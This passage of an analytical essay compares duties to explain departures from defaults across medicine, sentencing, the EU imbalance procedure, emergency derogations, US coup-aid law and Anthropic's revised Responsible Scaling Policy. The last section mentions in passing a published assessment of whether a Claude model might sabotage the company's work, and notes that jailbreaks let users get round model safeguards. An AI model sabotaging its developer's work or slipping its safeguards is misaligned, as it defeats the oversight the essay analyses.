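The doctors' prompt had a larger effect than might be expected, given that nobody had the job of reading the reasons and there was no set penalty for a bad one. Federal judges must satisfy an appeal court that can overturn the sentence, yet they sentence outside the guideline range in about half of cases. The reader's power therefore can't explain the results by itself.

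An appeal court also reviews only the cases that someone brings to it. In about half of the sentences outside the range in 2025, the prosecution had agreed to a lower sentence, so neither side had much reason to appeal. The Intercept reported that nobody in Kentucky oversaw how judges used the scores and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

Trust in the default probably matters more. Most doctors agree that antibiotics don't cure a cold, so the prompt asked them to follow a standard they already accepted. Judges have had more doubts about theirs. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) argues that risk scores can misrepresent risk in ways that undermine the legitimacy of both the scores and the officials who rely on them. In federal sentencing, judges acting without the prosecution's support go below the range about four times as often as above it. Sentences above and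 below the range should be closer to equal in number if judges left it only because individual cases were unusual, so many judges seem to think the ranges are too high.

Distrust of a default can be misplaced, though. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that when bail judges overrode an algorithm, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, apparently because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking events. A useful duty to explain would therefore require decision-makers to state what they know that the default leaves out, which would be harder for a judge who was only reacting to a recent event.

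Repetition made all these patterns visible. The clinicians in the follow-up had about 7,500 relevant visits in a year, or roughly 30 each if all of them stayed. With that many decisions, a clinic can calculate a rate for each doctor and compare them, even if every individual reason sounds plausible. Yang could detect harsh and lenient judges in the same way. But people who write the same kind of explanation every week can also learn which phrases pass without question.

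### From individual professionals to large institutions

A doctor gives up very little by not prescribing an antibiotic. The patient may be disappointed, and the visit may last a few minutes longer. Having to type a reason for prescribing one is about as much of a burden, so it can easily change the decision. An institution may have far more at stake. Suppose a company would lose £50 million in revenue by acting on a warning and could pay lawyers £50,000 to explain why it hadn't. The explanation would cost only 0.1% of the revenue the company keeps, so the rest of the pressure to act would have to come from the people who read it.

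Kentucky's judges show better than the doctors what happens when acting is risky for the person deciding. They have to win elections, and a release that goes wrong can end their careers. The American Constitution Society blames this political pressure for judges' reluctance to follow the recommendations. The judges had to give reasons, but nobody checked them, and the duty produced about a ninth of the releases that full compliance would have brought. A minister or chief executive facing a powerful opponent could have even more to lose than a judge.

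Having to write a reason before completing a prescription order can lead a doctor to reconsider it. In a large organisation, however, a board may make the decision and leave its lawyers or communications staff to write the explanation. The people who might notice that the reasons are weak then have no power over the decision. A rule could reduce this problem by requiring the board to approve the written reasons before it votes.

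Large institutional decisions are also often rare. Nobody can calculate a reliable rate of unjustified inaction for a ministry that faces one serious warning in ten years, or email it monthly comparisons with its peers. Readers have to judge each explanation on its own, which is harder than spotting an unusual doctor among hundreds. Researchers will also struggle to measure whether the duty works, since they can't expect a clear result from randomly assigning a dozen governments to give reasons.

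Some differences favour institutions. An important decision can attract scrutiny from journalists, opposition politicians and rival companies, while almost nobody reads the reason for one prescription. An institution can also keep a duty in place for decades, which matters if the effect lasts only as long as the duty does. The cover that Albright found may also be valuable, because an official acting against a powerful company could point to a published threshold instead of defending a personal choice. That would help only if the people likely to blame the official accepted the threshold, and the company would have a strong incentive to persuade them it was wrong.

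## The European Union's scoreboard of economic imbalances

Since 2012 the European Union has warned some governments every year about the state of their economies, and governments usually have more to lose by acting on a warning than doctors do. The EU's Macroeconomic Imbalance Procedure uses a scoreboard of many indicators with published thresholds, whereas the Basel guide for bank buffers uses only one indicator. Crossing a threshold can lead the European Commission, the EU's executive, to open an inquiry, but it doesn't call for a particular response. An inquiry can be followed by recommendations, a corrective plan and a fine. The Commission has often found imbalances serious enough for the corrective stage, but has never asked for it to begin.

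### Indicators and thresholds

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the EU mainly watched governments' deficits and debts. It missed a boom in private borrowing in several countries, which also made their public finances look healthier than they were. In response, the European Parliament and Council of the EU passed *Regulation (EU) No 1176/2011* (2011), which requires the Commission to publish a scoreboard and a report interpreting it each year.

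Since a revision in 2024 the scoreboard has had 13 headline indicators, on subjects from wages to house prices. Three of them are:

| Indicator | Threshold (% of GDP) | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Current account balance, three-year average | Below −4 or above +6 | The country lives on foreign credit, or spends too little at home |
| Net international investment position | Below −35 | Residents owe foreigners far more than they own abroad |
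| Government debt | Above 60 | The government may struggle to borrow in a crisis |

The current account is what a country earns from the rest of the world, mainly through trade and investments, minus what it pays.

The Regulation forbids the Commission to draw conclusions from "a mechanical reading" of these figures. A current account deficit of 5% might come from a poorer country importing machinery that will pay for itself, or from households borrowing to buy cars. The Commission therefore looks for the reasons behind each figure. Cyprus exceeded the deficit threshold in the 2019 alert report, and the Commission concluded in its *Annexes to COM(2018)758* (2018) that neither the structure of the economy nor the business cycle could account for this.

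The scoreboard is slow to detect imbalances. The European Court of Auditors' *Audit of the Macroeconomic Imbalance Procedure (MIP)* (2018) criticised it for using two-year-old data and multi-year averages. The Commission replied that it had not designed the alert report as an early warning system, although the Regulation gives early identification as its purpose. The Commission has since made its interpretation of the scoreboard more forward-looking. Its *Alert Mechanism Report* (2025) interpreted scoreboard figures for 2024 alongside forecasts up to 2027.

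### From an alert to a fine

The procedure has five steps:

1. In the autumn, the Commission publishes the alert report and names the countries that may have imbalances.
2. It carries out an in-depth review of each one, with visits and a much wider range of evidence, and without presuming that there is an imbalance.
3. If it finds one, the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, may recommend policies to the country.
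4. If the imbalance is "excessive", meaning severe, the Commission may ask the Council to open the corrective procedure. The country must then submit a plan with a timetable.
5. If the country doesn't carry out the plan, the Council declares it non-compliant. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1174/2011* (2011), a euro-area country must then make an interest-bearing deposit, which becomes an annual fine if it still doesn't act. Either one is 0.1% of its GDP.

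At the last step, a Commission recommendation to find a country non-compliant takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days, and the country concerned has no vote. This presumption of action makes it hard for governments to protect one another from a sanction. The fourth step has no such presumption, and the Council can't open the procedure unless the Commission asks it to.

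The Commission and the auditors disagree about how much discretion the Commission has at that point. A recital in the Regulation, part of its explanatory preamble, says that severe imbalances "should" lead to the corrective procedure. The Commission regards this as a political wish, because the EU treaty says only that the Commission "may" warn a country, and ordinary legislation can't remove discretion that the treaty gives.

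### Germany's surplus

Germany's current account surplus was just under the 6% threshold in the first two alert reports. In the third, published in November 2013, the three-year average was about 6.5%. The Commission opened an in-depth review and found an imbalance the following spring. The surplus kept growing, and for 2015 alone it was about 8.5% of GDP.

A surplus this large can mean that a country's households, companies and government spend little compared with what they earn. In its 2015 and 2016 reviews, the Commission concluded that Germany could spend more without breaking EU budget rules, and should do so to raise demand and public investment. In 2017 it added an analysis of how this would help the rest of the euro area, since Germans with more to spend would also buy more from their neighbours.

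The Council weakened the recommendation in 2016, when ministers deleted the part about Germany's room to spend, according to the European Court of Auditors. The rule that stops a country from voting on its own case covers only the corrective procedure, so it did not apply to this recommendation.

The Commission never classed the German imbalance as excessive. That is easier to defend because, under the Regulation, action is particularly pressing in countries with large deficits, and the Commission may judge surplus countries differently. The procedure was therefore gentlest with the countries that also faced the least outside pressure. Foreign lenders can force a deficit country to adjust by withdrawing their money, but nobody can put the same pressure on a surplus country.

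Higher energy prices cut Germany's surplus sharply in 2022, and Germany was not among the seven countries that the Commission reviewed for imbalances in 2026. In 2025 it changed its constitution to allow much more borrowing for defence and infrastructure, which was roughly what the Commission had been asking for. Fears about European security explain that decision better than a decade of reviews does. By November 2026 the Commission was examining whether Germany's budget deficit was too large, according to EUbusiness' *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (2026).

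### Sixty-seven findings and no corrective procedure

Between 2012 and 2016 the Commission made 67 findings of imbalance, 16 of them excessive. The European Court of Auditors traced what happened to each country a year later:

| Finding | Number | Improved | Unchanged | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance | 51 | 7 | 39 | 5 |
| Excessive imbalance | 16 | 2 | 14 | – |

The Commission did not ask for the corrective procedure in any of the 16 cases, although the auditors found that it had several times considered doing so. Italy entered the excessive category in 2014 and stayed there until 2024 without facing the procedure.

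The Commission had made this easier by adding categories. The Regulation mentions only imbalances and excessive imbalances, but by 2013 the Commission was using six classes, including one for excessive imbalances without a corrective procedure. Countries in this class received "specific monitoring", which meant extra visits and progress reports. The Commission could therefore respond to excessive imbalances without starting the corrective procedure that such a finding was supposed to lead to.

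The auditors also found that the scoreboard had little influence on later decisions. Countries with more indicators beyond their thresholds were more likely to face a review and a worse classification, but the relationship was very weak. One reason is that the Commission automatically reviewed any country in which it had found an imbalance the year before. This guarded against dropping a case too early, but it also meant that when another indicator crossed its threshold, it mattered mainly for countries not already under review.

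The decision on how to classify a country was more political. Commission staff gave clear technical advice that was consistent across countries and over time. The commissioners made the decision, with no formal procedure for considering that advice and little record of why they had rejected the corrective step. The Commission replied that the commissioners may depart from staff advice and are "not required to provide justifications".

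### The auditors' proposal to act or explain

The European Court of Auditors recommended replacing this open discretion with something close to a comply-or-explain duty. When the evidence showed an excessive imbalance, the Commission should ask for the corrective procedure unless specific circumstances weighed against it, in which case it should explain them clearly and publicly. The Court also wanted the Commission to publish its criteria for classifying imbalances and to propose writing the exceptions into law.

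The Commission agreed to explain better why it was not recommending the procedure. It rejected both the criteria and the change in the law, arguing that imbalances take too many forms for rules fixed in advance. The auditors had not proposed an automatic trigger, to which this would have been a reasonable objection.

Without criteria, though, the Commission could satisfy the duty with boilerplate, since "further dialogue is more promising" would fit almost any country. Publishing the staff's advice could provide a benchmark without a fixed formula, because commissioners who departed from it would have specific arguments to answer. But staff might soften their advice if they knew governments would read it.

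### Whether dialogue and publicity are enough

The Commission argues in its defence that the procedure works before it reaches the corrective stage. It says it first sought commitments from governments, gave them more detailed recommendations with deadlines, and monitored them closely, while keeping the corrective procedure in reserve. It also argues that the reviews helped governments agree on what was wrong.

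The auditors replied that never using the procedure had damaged its credibility and its power to deter. Some of their interviewees disagreed and thought that using it in unclear cases would do more harm. But the European Central Bank shared the auditors' criticism, and the Commission's own president, Jean-Claude Juncker, wrote in a 2015 report with four other heads of EU institutions that the procedure should be "triggered as soon as excessive imbalances are identified".

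An unused sanction can still work if governments change their policies to avoid it. If they were doing so, countries should rarely stay in the excessive category, yet 14 of the 16 were still there a year later. The Commission points out that heavy debts take years to reduce even under good policies, so a fairer test is whether governments followed its recommendations.

The auditors found that governments had fully or substantially carried out an extremely low share of the recommendations. The Commission answered that in 2013, 2015 and 2016 more than half had led to at least "some progress". A government can earn that rating by announcing promising measures it has not yet put into effect.

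The Commission's better evidence is that governments complied more with recommendations linked to imbalances than with other ones. But by 2016 it was linking more than 80% of its recommendations for countries with imbalances to those imbalances, and all of its recommendations for countries with excessive ones. The comparison was therefore largely between countries with imbalances and countries without them. Governments with nervous lenders have reasons to reform that safer ones lack, even without the Commission's monitoring.

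The Commission also cited a survey in which only about 10% of respondents called the procedure ineffective. The respondents were members of a committee of national officials from countries that had been under the procedure. They knew it well, but their governments had an interest in keeping it mild.

Bulgaria shows how hard it is to settle the argument from a single case. After its fourth-largest bank failed in 2014, the Commission moved Bulgaria up three levels to the excessive category, partly to push the authorities into acting. A year later, none of the financial risks the Commission had identified had materialised. The auditors thought the Commission had relied too much on one bank failure and then kept the classification without good reason. The Commission thought the warning had worked and that the underlying weaknesses in bank supervision still needed attention. The government prepared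 to borrow more in case other banks needed help, but the bank failure alone might have prompted it to do so.

Dialogue and publicity probably have some effect, but the record doesn't show that they can replace the final step. Repetition may also have weakened them. Governments had reason to expect a corrective procedure when the Commission first called an imbalance excessive, but by the tenth case they had good reason not to, so the label was less of a threat even if the analysis behind it was sound.

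### The 2026 round

In June 2026 the Commission published the results of seven in-depth reviews. It found that Greece, the Netherlands and Sweden no longer had imbalances, that Italy, Hungary and Slovakia still did, and that Romania's remained excessive (European Commission, *2026 Spring Semester Package presents a roadmap for advancing economic resilience*, 2026). Romania doesn't use the euro, so it couldn't be fined even if the Council opened the corrective procedure.

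The next alert report followed on 24 November. According to the China News Service report *欧盟“点名”5个成员国存在经济失衡风险* (李, 2026), the Commission will review the four remaining countries again in 2027 and will also review Bulgaria, because of that country's widening current account deficit, falling cost competitiveness, rising house prices and large volume of mortgages.

On the same day, the Commission recommended fining Bulgaria under a separate procedure for excessive budget deficits, according to The Sofia Globe's *Dombrovskis* (2026). It had proposed opening that procedure only in June. The budget rules make it easier to act quickly because they set one main limit, a deficit of 3% of GDP, and give each country a path for returning to it. The Commission can compare a government's spending with that path, but whether a country has followed a recommendation to improve competitiveness is much easier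 to dispute.

A more definite standard still leaves room for discretion. The Commission has put the budget procedure on hold for eight of the ten countries subject to it. Bulgaria's prime minister, Rumen Radev, called a proposed fine on Bulgaria unfair because other countries were failing to reduce their deficits, according to The Sofia Globe's *PM Radev says EC’s proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit* (2026). He added that Bulgaria was the first country to face such a proposal under the new budget rules.

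The imbalance warning also received some publicity in Bulgaria. The economist Petar Ganev wrote about it the next day, according to ФОКУС's *Петър Ганев* (2026). But the questions Radev had to answer when he arrived at a meeting of EU leaders were about the fine.

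## Governments that must justify emergency powers or name a coup

The European Commission could call an economic imbalance excessive without opening the corrective procedure that was supposed to follow. American officials dealing with coups abroad have sometimes avoided finding that a coup took place, because the law would then require a cut in aid. Human rights treaties take a softer approach, letting a government suspend some rights in an emergency if it reports what it is doing and why. The coup law and the treaties both deal with political power, and under the treaties the government giving the explanation may itself be the danger.

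### What a government must report

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a UN treaty that binds more than 170 states. Article 4 lets a state suspend some of its obligations, or "derogate", during an officially proclaimed emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The state may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it can never suspend certain rights, such as freedom from torture. It must also give its reasons. *Human rights treaty derogation and COVID-19* (Comstock, 2026) traces this duty to the drafting of the treaty, when negotiators thought notice without reasons would not be enough because governments had often abused emergency powers.

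Under the procedure described in *Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, 2011), the government tells the UN Secretary-General which rights it has suspended, why, and when the suspension ends. The Secretary-General passes this on to the other member states. They may challenge the suspension before the Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, but in practice they don't. The Committee mostly looks at emergencies when individuals complain or when a state's regular report comes up for review.

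A government that suspends rights under Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights must keep the Secretary General of the Council of Europe informed of "the measures which it has taken and the reasons therefor" (Mental Health Law Online, *Article 15 text*). The European Court of Human Rights can then decide whether the suspension was lawful, and its judgments are binding.

These duties are stricter than the UK Corporate Governance Code, because a good explanation doesn't excuse a suspension that goes too far. In principle, they also give governments a reason to file a notice, since a government that doesn't file one remains bound by the whole treaty. But *Human Rights in Times of Emergency* (Binder, Cerna and colleagues, 2025) points out that courts and committees consider an emergency even without a notice when they judge whether a restriction was proportionate. A government that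 never filed may therefore lose little.

Russia declared no emergency in the Second Chechen War, which began in 1999. It filed no notice under Article 15 and called the fighting an anti-terrorist operation. Binder and colleagues think it probably wanted to avoid recognising an armed conflict, which would have meant accepting obligations under the laws of war. The European Court of Human Rights then judged Russia's conduct by peacetime standards.

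### Which governments file notices

Hafner-Burton and colleagues found 586 notices from 33 states, filed up to 2008 under the Covenant and the European and American human rights conventions. Peru filed 264 of them, largely because its constitution limits each emergency to 60 days and the government has to issue a new declaration to extend it.

They then looked at 1,193 cases from 1977 to 2007, each a year in which a country that could have derogated had an emergency. Governments derogated in about a fifth of them. In some of the others they may not have needed to, because the emergencies include natural disasters and unrest that a government can sometimes handle without suspending rights.

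The odds of derogating were nearly four times as high in stable democracies with courts that could overrule the executive as in countries with neither. Elections without such courts seemed to make no difference. The measure records whether a court has this power, not whether its judges are willing to use it.

Hafner-Burton and colleagues argue that governments file notices mainly for voters and judges at home. In a notice, a government tells them that its suspension of rights is lawful and temporary, which gains it time but also lets them check what it does next. If it reports that it is restricting public assembly in one region for 12 months because of riots, its critics can see whether it restricts other rights, extends the restrictions to other regions or keeps them for a second year. A government that has no reason to fear voters or judges doesn't need to gain time, and a notice would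 only draw attention to what it is doing.

If this is right, the duty to explain works worst in the countries where emergency powers are most dangerous. The content of the notices fits the theory. On average, 89% of notices gave some information about which rights the government had suspended, and 86% gave some about how long the suspension would last. The figure for duration was about 30 percentage points higher where courts could overrule the executive. These figures include notices that gave very little information.

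A government can also file notices for so long that they become routine. Israel has had a derogation in force since 1991. Wallace (2020), in *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights*, argues that European states also misuse Article 15 to cover entrenched problems for years. Peru filed an average of 16 or 17 notices a year between 1983 and 1992. The notices did not stop its president, Alberto Fujimori, from suspending the constitution in April 1992 with the army's support, closing Congress and purging the judiciary, the institutions that might have acted on them.

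### Notices during the pandemic

COVID-19 gave nearly every government the same reason to use emergency powers at about the same time, which makes their reporting easier to compare. Guatemala was the first to notify the UN, on 10 March 2020. *Guidelines for stakeholders to monitor violations of the International Covenant* (Shirane, 2021) reports that almost 80 countries had declared a state of emergency by early 2021 but only 18 had sent a notice. Comstock counted about 20 notifying states through February 2021, or 12% of the 173 that could have filed. The Human Rights Committee (2020) had reminded governments of their duty to notify in April 2020, after learning that several had taken emergency measures without reporting them.

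The Covenant allows proportionate limits on movement and assembly to protect public health, so a government could close borders or ban crowds without derogating. A missing notice was therefore not always a breach, and it is hard to tell whether a government that filed none stayed within the normal rules or ignored them. Binder and colleagues report that many states with very drastic measures filed nothing, while a few with milder measures filed notices.

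Of 22 states that derogated from the Covenant over COVID-19, only 15 described the measures they had taken in their notices, according to a study by Veronika Haász and Melinda Szappanyos that Binder and colleagues cite. Notices often arrived weeks or months after the emergency began. According to Comstock, some states write several pages and others only a sentence or two. Ten states notified the body that oversees the American convention, but only four of these also notified the UN.

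A government can give useful notice of its emergency measures even in a severe emergency. Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine sent the UN a list of measures that included curfews, travel restrictions, evacuations and the seizure of private property.

Comstock also tested what prompted governments to file derogations during the pandemic. They were more likely to file as the World Health Organization issued more statements and deaths rose worldwide, but the severity of the outbreak at home generally made no difference. Under the Covenant, the threat to the nation itself is supposed to justify a derogation. Governments may have been taking sensible precautions before the virus reached them, or the WHO's statements may have given them a respectable reason to cite. It is hard to be sure because alarm was spreading everywhere in the same few weeks.

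Chaudhry, Comstock and Heiss (2024) provide the most encouraging evidence. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* tracks 139 countries week by week until June 2021. Governments that were weakening democratic checks were more likely than others to derogate. But among these governments, those that derogated were less likely than the rest to adopt abusive or discriminatory policies. Their other paper, *Pandemic Pass?*, found that states that derogated kept their emergency measures temporary and did not violate the rights that no emergency can suspend.

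This could mean that putting limits in writing restrained governments, or equally that governments planning to behave well were more willing to file. Filing also did not always prevent abuse or keep the media free where democracy was already eroding.

### An automatic cut in aid after a coup

American law treats coups in other countries more rigidly. Section 7008 of the annual law that funds foreign aid bars certain assistance to a government if the army deposed its "duly elected" head or played a decisive role in the removal. The rule dates from the 1980s, when members of Congress worried about a coup in El Salvador, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). It mainly stops military aid. It exempts programmes that promote democracy, and other laws protect most humanitarian aid.

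The aid cut is automatic only once the State Department finds that a coup took place, and the law sets no deadline or required form for that finding. It also leaves "duly elected" undefined. If officials make no finding, the aid continues. An automatic trigger that depends on a finding nobody has to make is therefore close to open discretion. An AI company would have a similar incentive not to declare a threshold crossed if its own policy then required it to stop work.

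The Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025) describes several cases in which officials did not apply the rule. They include these five:

| Case | What happened | American position |
|---|---|---|
| Honduras, 2009 | Soldiers arrested the president and forced him into exile | A coup, but not a "military coup", partly because the legislature and courts had endorsed it |
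| Niger, 2010 | The army ousted the president | He had extended his own rule unlawfully, which suggested he was no longer duly elected |
| Burkina Faso, 2014 | Commanders pressed the president to resign during protests | A "popular uprising" |
| Zimbabwe, 2017 | The army seized key sites and pressed the president to resign | Officials did not call it a coup |
| Chad, 2021 | A military council took power after the president died in battle | Officials did not call it a coup |

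In Honduras and Niger, officials suspended aid even without a formal finding, which left them free to restart programmes when they chose. Officials have also applied the rule many times, including to Thailand in 2014, Mali in 2020, and Guinea and Burma in 2021.

### Egypt and Niger

In July 2013 the Egyptian army deposed Mohamed Morsi, who had won a presidential election a year earlier, and suspended the constitution. These facts fit Section 7008 closely. But Egypt was receiving about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid and was a central partner in the region. The State Department never issued a finding on whether a coup had taken place, and the administration held that the law did not require one. That October, the administration withheld some weapons as a matter of policy. Starting with the 2014 budget, Congress allowed conditional aid to Egypt regardless of other legal restrictions.

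Niger's army overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July 2023. The United States had given Niger more than $500 million in military equipment and training and spent over $100 million on an air base at Agadez, according to the International Crisis Group. American officials avoided the word "coup" for weeks. The cut in aid depends on a determination about the facts, so using the word would not have triggered it, as Lawfare, a website on national security law, pointed out. But an official who used the word would have had to explain why no determination had followed. The State Department made one on 10 October, about eleven weeks after the coup.

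The United States may have had a good reason to delay. While Bazoum's return still seemed possible, it could bargain with the threat of cutting aid, and a coup finding would have ended that leverage. A finding is also difficult to reverse. Lawfare's *The Complexities of Calling a Coup a Coup* explains that, before Congress changed the law, aid could resume only after a democratically elected government had taken office. When aid resumed therefore depended largely on the people who had carried out the coup. Officials who might need to restart a programme within months had a strong reason not to make a finding.

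### The waiver

Congress added a waiver in the 2023 budget to make the rule's use more consistent and transparent. The Secretary of State can now exempt individual programmes from the cut by certifying to the congressional appropriations committees that the exemption serves national security. The Secretary must first consult other agencies, and officials must notify the committees before spending the money. The State Department first used the waiver in 2024, to help Gabon with maritime security after its 2023 coup.

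The waiver makes the cut the default and has officials explain any exception to Congress. This should make it easier for them to acknowledge a coup, because they no longer have to choose between denying it and losing every programme the rule covers.

The State Department already had the waiver when it spent eleven weeks deciding whether the takeover in Niger was a coup. One case can't show whether the decision would have taken longer, or never come, without the waiver. But the waiver only helps after officials find that a coup has occurred, and they still have no deadline for deciding. The Congressional Research Service raises the possibility of setting a deadline and of giving Congress or independent third parties a role in the decision.

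The rule applies when soldiers remove an elected leader, but even with better enforcement it would not cover an elected leader who seizes or keeps power unconstitutionally. Fujimori's closure of Congress in 1992 would not have met the test, because he was still in office. A president who ignores term limits does not meet it either.

### Which rule told outsiders more

Outsiders can learn more from a detailed derogation notice than from anything Section 7008 requires officials to publish. A notice like Ukraine's lists what the government is doing, specifically enough for critics to check later, while a coup finding only confirms an event people have already seen on the news. In Egypt's case, outsiders lacked the American government's reasoning, which the law did not require officials to give.

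When officials did give reasons, others could respond to them. After the State Department distinguished a "coup d'état" from a "military coup" in Honduras, Congress changed the provision's heading from "military coup" to "coup d'état". The State Department stayed silent about Egypt, so Congress had no argument to answer in this way.

The missing coup finding was easier to challenge than the missing notices because everyone knew that Morsi had fallen, and journalists could ask every day why there was no finding. Few people notice when a government fails to notify the UN, and those who do can't easily tell whether it needed to. A duty to explain is easier to enforce if the triggering event is public and the explanation has a deadline. The treaties require immediate notice but have no effective penalty for lateness, and Section 7008 sets no deadline.

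### What courts and legislatures added

Governments' explanations had consequences when independent courts reviewed them, though the courts usually examined particular measures and not the emergency itself. In November 2001 the British government derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that an emergency existed but ruled against the detentions because they were out of proportion to the threat and applied only to foreigners, although British citizens could be dangerous too. The European Court of Human Rights later reached the same conclusion.

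Courts can be slow, however. After the Paris terrorist attacks of 2015, French officials used emergency powers to confine people to their homes on suspicion of violence connected with a climate summit. *Article 15*, a European Court of Human Rights guide to its own decisions, lists the court's judgment on these orders under May 2024, more than eight years after the summit. Colombia's constitution deals with delay by requiring the government to send its emergency decrees to the Constitutional Court the day after issuing them.

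Many constitutions also require the legislature to approve an emergency or its extension. This is a weak check if the president controls the legislature. El Salvador declared an emergency over gang violence in March 2022, and its legislature has to renew it every 30 days. The legislature, where President Nayib Bukele's party holds a large majority, repeatedly extended the emergency for more than three years. The same party had replaced the judges of the constitutional court in 2021.

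South Korea shows how much independent institutions can do. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The constitution requires a president to notify the Assembly without delay and to lift martial law if a majority of its members demands it. Of the 300 members, 190 got into the building and voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. Won (2025), in *Symposium on South Korea’s Martial Law Declaration Part 3*, argues that the declaration also failed to meet the Covenant's requirements.

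Yoon explained that he had meant martial law as a warning to the public about an obstructive opposition. The Constitutional Court rejected this explanation in April 2025 and removed him from office. It ruled that a political deadlock was not an emergency that called for soldiers, that the law did not allow martial law as a warning, and that Yoon had not properly notified the Assembly. Unlike most courts, it was willing to decide whether the emergency had existed. But the Assembly had stopped Yoon four months earlier without waiting for his reasons, and could do so only because enough members got past the soldiers and police around the building.

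## Anthropic's change from a pause commitment to published risk reports

American officials sometimes avoided calling a takeover a coup because the law would then have required them to cut aid. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, had a similar reason to avoid declaring that a model had become dangerous. Until February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards once a model reached certain abilities, and a pause if the company couldn't provide them. Anthropic then replaced much of this with a duty to publish its assessment of the risks and its reasons for going ahead. In November it announced that it had met the policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A similar finding could have stopped training under the old policy, but the firmest consequences now concern publication and outside review.

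### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky explained the reasoning behind such policies in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have particular protections in place if a model gains a particular dangerous ability, and to delay training or release if those protections aren't ready. People who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can still agree on such a rule, because those who think such models are decades away expect the promise to impose no burden until then.

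Anthropic published its first version in September 2023. The last version of this kind was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Three of its thresholds were:

| If a model could | Anthropic had to have |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction | Protection against misuse, and against theft of the model by criminals and other non-state attackers |
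| Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | The same protection against theft, and a written case that it had made the risk from models with harmful goals acceptable |
| Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At minimum, protection against theft by states |

The company had to treat a threshold as crossed unless it could show that a model was far enough below it, so action was the default. If the safeguards weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Otherwise the company would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete it. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until it met the security standard.

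These rules depended on the company's own judgment, although they look close to an automatic trigger. The same two people decided whether a model was below the threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough, and then informed the board.

The policy also had an escape clause in a footnote, which said Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. The policy did not require anyone outside the company to verify the competitor's progress or lack of safeguards.

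Anthropic could change the standard as well. Version 2.2, a minor revision, expanded the kinds of employees whose thefts the security standard did not have to stop. It took effect in May 2025, the month the company first deployed models with its new safeguards against biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic explained that large numbers of people were more likely to get unguarded access to a model through a jailbreak, a way of getting round its safeguards, than through theft. That reason was specific enough for outsiders to dispute, but it came from the company whose work the change reduced.

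### The reluctance to declare a threshold crossed

Karnofsky, who went on to work at Anthropic, later argued that this design gave the company the wrong incentives. For example, it made the company reluctant to declare that a threshold had been crossed, because doing so would trigger requirements it might not be able to meet. Staff who ran the tests had reason to hope for a low result, and the tests left plenty of room for interpretation.

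A decision in February 2026 shows how much discretion the policy left Anthropic. The company determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of an entry-level researcher. But Anthropic (2026) added that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, which covered some of the same ground as the written case that crossing the entry-level researcher threshold would have required. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and the current version does not include that threshold. The judgment about Opus 4.6 may have been correct, but an outsider couldn't tell, because a company trying to avoid the consequences of crossing the threshold would have written much the same thing.

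In its own explanation for the rewrite, Anthropic put more weight on competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The old escape clause already covered part of this problem by letting Anthropic relax its safeguards if a reckless competitor reached a threshold. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build an equally advanced model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, and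 its own protections fall short of theirs. When it is unclear what competitors are doing, the company is now free to continue, whereas the old policy kept its safeguards in force.

### What the current policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For each threshold, it recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, but Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting that standard unilaterally. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

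The firmest duties are about disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report that:

- covers all its public models and the riskiest of its internal ones
- says whether it believes it has crossed any threshold, and where relevant whether it meets the recommended standard
- explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why
- describes noteworthy departures from the practices in its previous report

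If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. If the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other developers' models would create much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must both give explicit approval. This requirement checks the excuse that is easiest to abuse, but it also gives executives a reason to describe the risk as low in absolute terms, because they can then decide without that approval.

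Anthropic may redact a report to comply with the law, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to keep dangerous information from the public. It must disclose that each redaction exists and tries to give a short reason. At least 200 employees must see the full version. Until July, the policy promised the full version to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions.

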